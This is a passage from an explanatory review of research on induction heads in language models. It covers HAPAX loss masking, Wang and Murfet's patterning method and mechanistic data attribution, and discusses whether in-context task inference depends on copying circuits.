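They also trained a model with a stricter mask, because near-repetitions might still teach copying. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but the model represents them by similar vectors (their cosine similarity is 0.84, where 1 means the same direction). The stricter mask treats two tokens as the same if their cosine similarity is above 0.3, a deliberately low threshold, and it removes 52.5% of the training tokens.

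A fourth model controlled for the smaller number of tokens in the loss. Its mask removed as many tokens from each text as HAPAX does, but at random. This run lasted only 5,000 steps, which is long enough for induction heads to form.

#### Attempts to block induction heads directly

Şahin and colleagues first tried to stop induction more directly, by adding the average induction score of all heads to the loss so that training would lower it. They tried two versions, and both failed. When they measured the score on random sequences, the model learned to avoid the induction pattern on those sequences but kept it in ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text, the score fell, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads had learned to attend one position away from the usual place and read the information from there.

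In a smaller model with 160 million parameters, the researchers reset the weights of any head whose induction score rose above 0.3. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as one trained without resets. When they also reset the optimizer's record of past updates to those heads, training got stuck and the induction scores of all the heads rose.

These failures complicate any test of the dependence claim. As long as copying lowers the loss, models tend to learn some way to copy, and a model with a low induction score may still have learned one.

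### How much copying was left

The main test of copying used 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens. The model saw each sequence once in full, then again up to the second-to-last token, and had to predict the last one. At step 5,000, the control was right 93.7% of the time, the model with the random mask 93.5%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. Since masking a third of the tokens at random barely affected copying, the HAPAX model failed to learn it because its mask removed the tokens that copying predicts.

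The HAPAX model seems to have got better at copying later in training. By the end, its copying accuracy was 66% below the control's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. HAPAX therefore greatly weakened copying but didn't eliminate it. The stricter mask came much closer, with accuracy 89% below the control's.

The HAPAX model also did worse than the control on extractive tasks, whose answers are in the prompt. The control correctly gave the first of five words 95.6% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the HAPAX model. The control correctly picked out a person's name from a sentence 72.0% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model did better on only one of the extractive tasks with a statistically significant difference.

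In the control, 12 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8, and their scores rose suddenly and then declined. In the HAPAX model, only one head reached that level, and it took about 1,800 steps to emerge.

Some heads in the HAPAX model attended to the token that an induction head would copy, but lowered its probability. Şahin and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest induction scores in each model and disabled them one at a time. They found that six of the ten in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the repeated token, compared with two in the control. The mask may explain this, because at the positions that count toward the HAPAX loss, the token that came next last time is always wrong. A head that attends to it and lowers its probability is therefore useful.

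Şahin and colleagues propose another reason why some of the attention pattern survives. Besides supporting induction, previous-token heads also help the model put together words that are split into several tokens. Once these heads exist, later heads can use their output. To test this, the researchers took the output of layer 4 from the control at step 5,000, where there was a strong previous-token head, and inserted it into the same model before training. The highest induction score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads with the highest scores after the insertion were also among the control's top five at the end of training. The increase is small, but some heads seem to be slightly biased towards induction by chance before training starts.

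Previous-token heads survive HAPAX training, which limits what the method can test. Small transformers can use the same first-layer step for copying and for inferring tasks. If language models do too, HAPAX would leave much of that shared step in place. Disabling the top two previous-token heads reduced the control's accuracy to nearly zero. The effect was smaller in the HAPAX model and smaller still with the stricter mask, which Şahin and colleagues take as a sign that these models spread the computation over more components.

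### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues measured task inference with 34 abstractive tasks, using five demonstrations each. Twenty-six tasks came from Todd and colleagues, and the other eight translate single words into English. The researchers scored each model on two versions of the test. The standard version draws the demonstrations at random, so in a task with few possible answers, the correct answer often appears among them. The other version excludes every demonstration that has the same answer as the test question.

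The table gives average accuracy in percent for the models with a billion parameters. "Excluded" means the right answer does not appear in the demonstrations.

| Tasks | Control, standard | HAPAX, standard | Stricter mask, standard | Control, excluded | HAPAX, excluded | Stricter mask, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 18.3 | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.3 |
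| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Labeling passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |

In the standard version, the HAPAX model did almost as well as the control (19.5% against 20.6%). With the answer excluded, it did better (22.1% against 15.1%), and it was ahead on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was significant. If the strong version of the dependence claim were true, a model that copies so badly should show at least some damage, but on average it shows none.

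However, the lead of seven points probably overstates how well the HAPAX model infers tasks, because the model has learned to avoid repeating what it has just seen. The clearest case is labeling a film review as positive or negative. When the right answer is excluded from the five demonstrations, they all carry the other label, so avoiding repetition helps. The HAPAX model scored 36.8% and the control 2.7%. In the standard version, both labels usually appear and avoiding repetition hurts. The HAPAX model scored 17.4%, far below chance, and the control 64.6%. Neither version is a fair comparison for tasks with so few possible answers.

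The tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation give a better comparison, because their answers hardly ever repeat and excluding repeated answers barely changes the scores. The control averaged 13.0% on these 12 tasks and the HAPAX model 17.3%. The HAPAX model formed the past tense of 78.2% of verbs correctly, and the control 55.3%. On the capitals of countries, where excluding repeated answers also makes little difference, the HAPAX model scored 42.3% and the control about 30%.

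Even these gains may come from less copying rather than better task inference. A model that copies too readily will sometimes answer "fast:" with "small" from an earlier demonstration, and copying less would raise its score without changing how it represents the task. The control does seem to copy too readily. When the two models continued passages of ordinary text, the control soon began repeating itself, and an automated judge rated 84% of its continuations as not fluent. Counting how many of the control's wrong answers come from the demonstrations would help test this explanation.

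The averaging in the loss could also have helped the HAPAX model. With about a third of the tokens excluded, each remaining token gets about 1.5 times the weight, and these tokens form new combinations of words rather than repeated phrases. The model may therefore have learned more about vocabulary and facts, which could have offset some harm from losing induction. The result rules out a large net harm from suppressing copying, but not the loss of a smaller benefit.

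#### The stricter mask

The model that copied least also did worst on most abstractive tasks. It averaged 10.9% in the standard version, about half the control's average, and 12.8% with the answer excluded, slightly below the control's. Taken alone, this seems to support the weak version of the dependence claim, that copying helps.

But the stricter mask removes more than half of the training tokens, including many that no form of copying could have predicted. Şahin and colleagues treat it as a stress test for this reason. The model could be worse simply because it had less to learn from. A random mask of the same size would separate the two explanations, but the only random mask they tried was matched in size to the ordinary HAPAX mask, and they report the resulting model's copying and loss, not its accuracy on tasks.

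Performance did not drop on every task. The stricter model was the best of the three at translation and antonyms, giving the right antonym 7.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for HAPAX and 0.7% for the control. Because this model copied the least, its results suggest that inferring the relation between two words does not depend on literal copying.

These figures also show that the models can do little. All three fail on most antonym prompts, so any of them would probably fail to complete "hot:cold, big:small, fast:" with "slow". Accuracy on most tasks improved when the prompt had five demonstrations instead of one, which suggests that the models do use the examples. But extra examples also make the format clearer, which may explain part of the improvement.

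### When the ability appears

To test whether a model without induction heads learns to infer tasks later than a model with them, Şahin and colleagues saved each model every 100 steps and compared the curves with the answer excluded. The two models began to improve at about the same time. In two further pairs of runs, accuracy for both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose together.

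In those runs, the control's token-loss difference had already peaked at step 1,600, so in an ordinary model copying comes first and abstractive accuracy follows soon after. On its own, that order would fit the idea that copying helps the model develop abstractive abilities. But accuracy also starts to rise at about step 3,000 in a model that never forms many induction heads, without the delay that the weak version predicts.

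The timing is also relevant to the Pythia curves, in which few-shot accuracy improves long before FV scores start to rise at around step 16,000. Some of that early improvement probably comes from copying answers. Over all of training, excluding the answer from the prompt changed the control's accuracy by 4.7 points on average and the HAPAX model's by only 0.8. But copying can't explain the improvement from step 3,000 onwards, because the right answer was not in those prompts.

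#### Token-loss difference without the copyable tokens

The token-loss difference gives a different picture of the same models. In the further runs, it reached 0.45 in the control and then settled at 0.42. In the HAPAX model, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, so the model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. This is probably a direct result of the mask, because more of the tokens late in a text complete pairs that have occurred before, and the HAPAX model has learned to predict new continuations.

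By this measure alone, HAPAX would seem to have abolished in-context learning, so Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could have been copied. The control's sudden jump disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The HAPAX model's losses on these tokens were slightly lower at both positions, as expected of a model trained only on tokens that could not be copied.

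The jump that Olsson and colleagues took as a sign of in-context learning in general is therefore mostly a jump in copying. On tokens that copying can't predict, models gradually get better at using context, whether or not induction heads form.

### FV heads in the HAPAX model

Şahin and colleagues also used Todd and colleagues' patching test to look for FV heads, and found them in the HAPAX model. Disabling these heads harmed abstractive tasks more than disabling the heads with the highest induction scores. This comparison is weak evidence about induction, because many of the high-scoring heads in this model don't copy, but the presence of FV heads is more informative. Concept induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning, also developed about as strongly as in the control.

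The paper plots the induction score of every head through training but doesn't match these curves with FV scores, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether FV heads start as induction heads.

Only one head in the HAPAX model ever had an induction score above 0.8, which limits how many of its FV heads can have started as strong induction heads. By the 2% rule, a model with 128 heads has about three FV heads, so at least two of them never passed 0.8. They might still have gone through a weaker form of induction, and the Pythia heads that changed roles may not all have scored above 0.8 either.

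The existing models allow a closer test, because the control and the HAPAX model started from the same weights and Şahin and colleagues have published checkpoints. Suppose a head in the control first performs induction and later becomes an FV head. If the same head in the HAPAX model becomes an FV head without the earlier stage, then it did not need to perform induction first. If different heads become FV heads in the HAPAX model, induction may at least influence which heads encode tasks. The result would also help decide between Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures, because an FV head that combines induction with something else should be weaker where training discourages induction.

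### More runs and a larger model

The main results come from one run of each kind. The two further pairs of runs used different random seeds, but also different hardware and a different number format, and they stopped at 18,000 steps. They show the same pattern, with eight and nine heads passing an induction score of 0.8 in the two controls, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models.

With 2.8 billion parameters and 25,000 steps, the results favored HAPAX more strongly. The HAPAX model scored 25.2% in the standard version, and the control scored 23.0%. With the answer excluded, the scores were 30.3% and 18.4%, and the HAPAX model was ahead on all 29 tasks where the difference was significant. Again, the labeling tasks exaggerate the gap. On film reviews, the HAPAX model scored 86.7% with the answer excluded but only 28.8% in the standard version. But it was also ahead on translation (13.3%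 against 9.6%) and antonyms (7.9% against 2.3%), where avoiding a small set of labels can't explain the difference. There was no run with the stricter mask at this size.

The length of training is a more serious limitation than the number of runs. The main HAPAX run used 41.7 billion tokens, about twice the compute-optimal amount for a model with a billion parameters. But Pythia was trained on 300 billion, and its FV scores keep rising from around step 16,000 to the end. The HAPAX run therefore covers less than 4,000 steps of that rise. It shows that the first stage of abstractive ability doesn't need normal induction heads. Copying might still matter later, if FV heads that grew out of induction heads eventually become stronger than the others. A full-length run would show whether the HAPAX model keeps up with a normally trained one.

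### Preventing induction heads in a very small model

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, suppressed induction in a similar way, but they chose tokens by measuring which ones a trained model's heads respond to, whereas HAPAX applies a fixed rule about repeated pairs. Their model has three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no multilayer perceptrons.

They began by making many small random changes to the weights of one head and recording the effect on the loss. The susceptibility of the head to a particular token is

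$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L - L^*,\; \ell - L\big)$$

where $L$ is the average loss after a change, $L^*$ the average loss before it, and $\ell$ the loss on that token. It estimates how giving the token more weight in training would alter the head's freedom to vary without harming the model. To first order, the effects of reweighting many tokens add up:

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

Here $dh$ lists the changes in the token weights, $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the heads, and $\chi$ is now the table of all the susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet choose the change they want in the heads and solve this equation for the smallest reweighting that should produce it. They call this patterning and describe it as the reverse of interpretability, which starts from a trained model and works out its structure.

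Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The second most important direction in which these vary across tokens separates tokens that complete a repeated pair from most others. To alter the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on tokens at the repeated-pair end of this direction by zero, one, two or four, with smaller adjustments for tokens closer to the middle. They trained four new models with each setting.

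With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed at all. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and reached higher induction scores. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. Both ways of choosing the tokens therefore lead to the same conclusion, that induction heads form because completing repeated pairs helps predict the training text. HAPAX takes far less computation because it only searches the text for repetitions, whereas measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model.

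In these models, previous-token heads were also weaker when the repeated pairs had no weight, and stronger when the pairs had more weight. More of these heads remained under HAPAX. The small model has only two layers and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, so previous-token heads may have little use in it apart from induction. They have other uses in a larger model, so preventing them from forming there would probably require more than removing the reward for copying.

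Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot tasks, and a model this small could hardly have performed them. Their results therefore show how to prevent induction heads but not whether anything else depends on them. The models with no weight on repeated pairs had the highest loss on ordinary text, and the gap opened around when induction heads would have formed, but being unable to copy would produce such a gap by itself.

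### Delaying or speeding up induction heads

*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, published in January 2026, reports that changing how fast induction heads form also changes in-context learning. It presents this as causal evidence that in-context learning builds on induction heads, which seems at first to contradict HAPAX.

The study used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. To find out which training texts help an induction head form, the researchers estimated the influence of each text $z$ on a chosen head:

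$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The function $f$ measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences, and $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the text $z$. Both gradients are with respect to the head's own weights only. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, which affects how far training can move each weight. A positive score means giving the text more weight in training should strengthen copying.

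In the smallest model, they scored about a million texts from steps 1,000 to 1,999, when the head forms. The highest-scoring texts were full of repetition and included XML files with recurring tags and codes, LaTeX, program code and strings of meaningless characters such as "AczgAczgAczg".

The researchers then retrained the models, either repeating the top texts (usually about a tenth of those they had scored) or leaving them out of the updates. Induction heads formed sooner when the top texts were repeated and later when they were left out. Repeating or removing the same number of random texts had almost no effect. Texts chosen to match the top ones in their repeated phrases, subject area and variety had a smaller effect than the top texts, so the repetition of short phrases doesn't fully explain the result.

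In every case, the induction scores eventually reached similar levels. Even when the researchers blocked updates from 95% of the texts during this period, the score rose noticeably. Blocking whole texts is a weaker intervention than HAPAX or patterning because nearly every remaining text still contains some repeated phrases. Removing the repeated pairs removes the reward for copying from every text.

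#### What the study measured as in-context learning

The in-context learning score rose and fell with the induction scores. This score is the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens, measured on Wikipedia articles, which makes it a variant of the token-loss difference with the sign reversed. But the study doesn't test the models on few-shot tasks.

HAPAX gave the same result on this kind of measure. Suppressing copying eliminated the improvement from early to late tokens, and the models differed almost entirely on tokens they could have copied. The two studies agree that induction heads account for much of the drop in loss through a text. They would conflict only if this drop also measured the ability to infer a task, but the HAPAX models kept that ability without the drop.

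*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes its result as extending the ablation experiments of Crosbie and Shutova. That comparison is doubtful. The result is that predictions on Wikipedia improved when a copying head was made to form faster, which doesn't bear on Crosbie and Shutova's finding because they measured performance on few-shot tasks.

It is also unclear whether the induction heads account for the whole effect. A model that reads more XML and repeated strings may improve at using earlier text in several ways, and the researchers acknowledge that other factors could contribute. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became weaker while others became stronger, and the induction score of one head fell by 0.26. Changing the training text therefore alters several heads, even when the researchers choose the texts for their effect on one.

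Few-shot tests would add little for models of this size, because FV heads may not emerge in the smaller ones. It would be more practical to recalculate the in-context learning score on tokens that don't complete an earlier pair. If repeating the influential texts still improved the score on those tokens, that would be the first sign from these experiments that stronger induction heads help a model do something other than copy.
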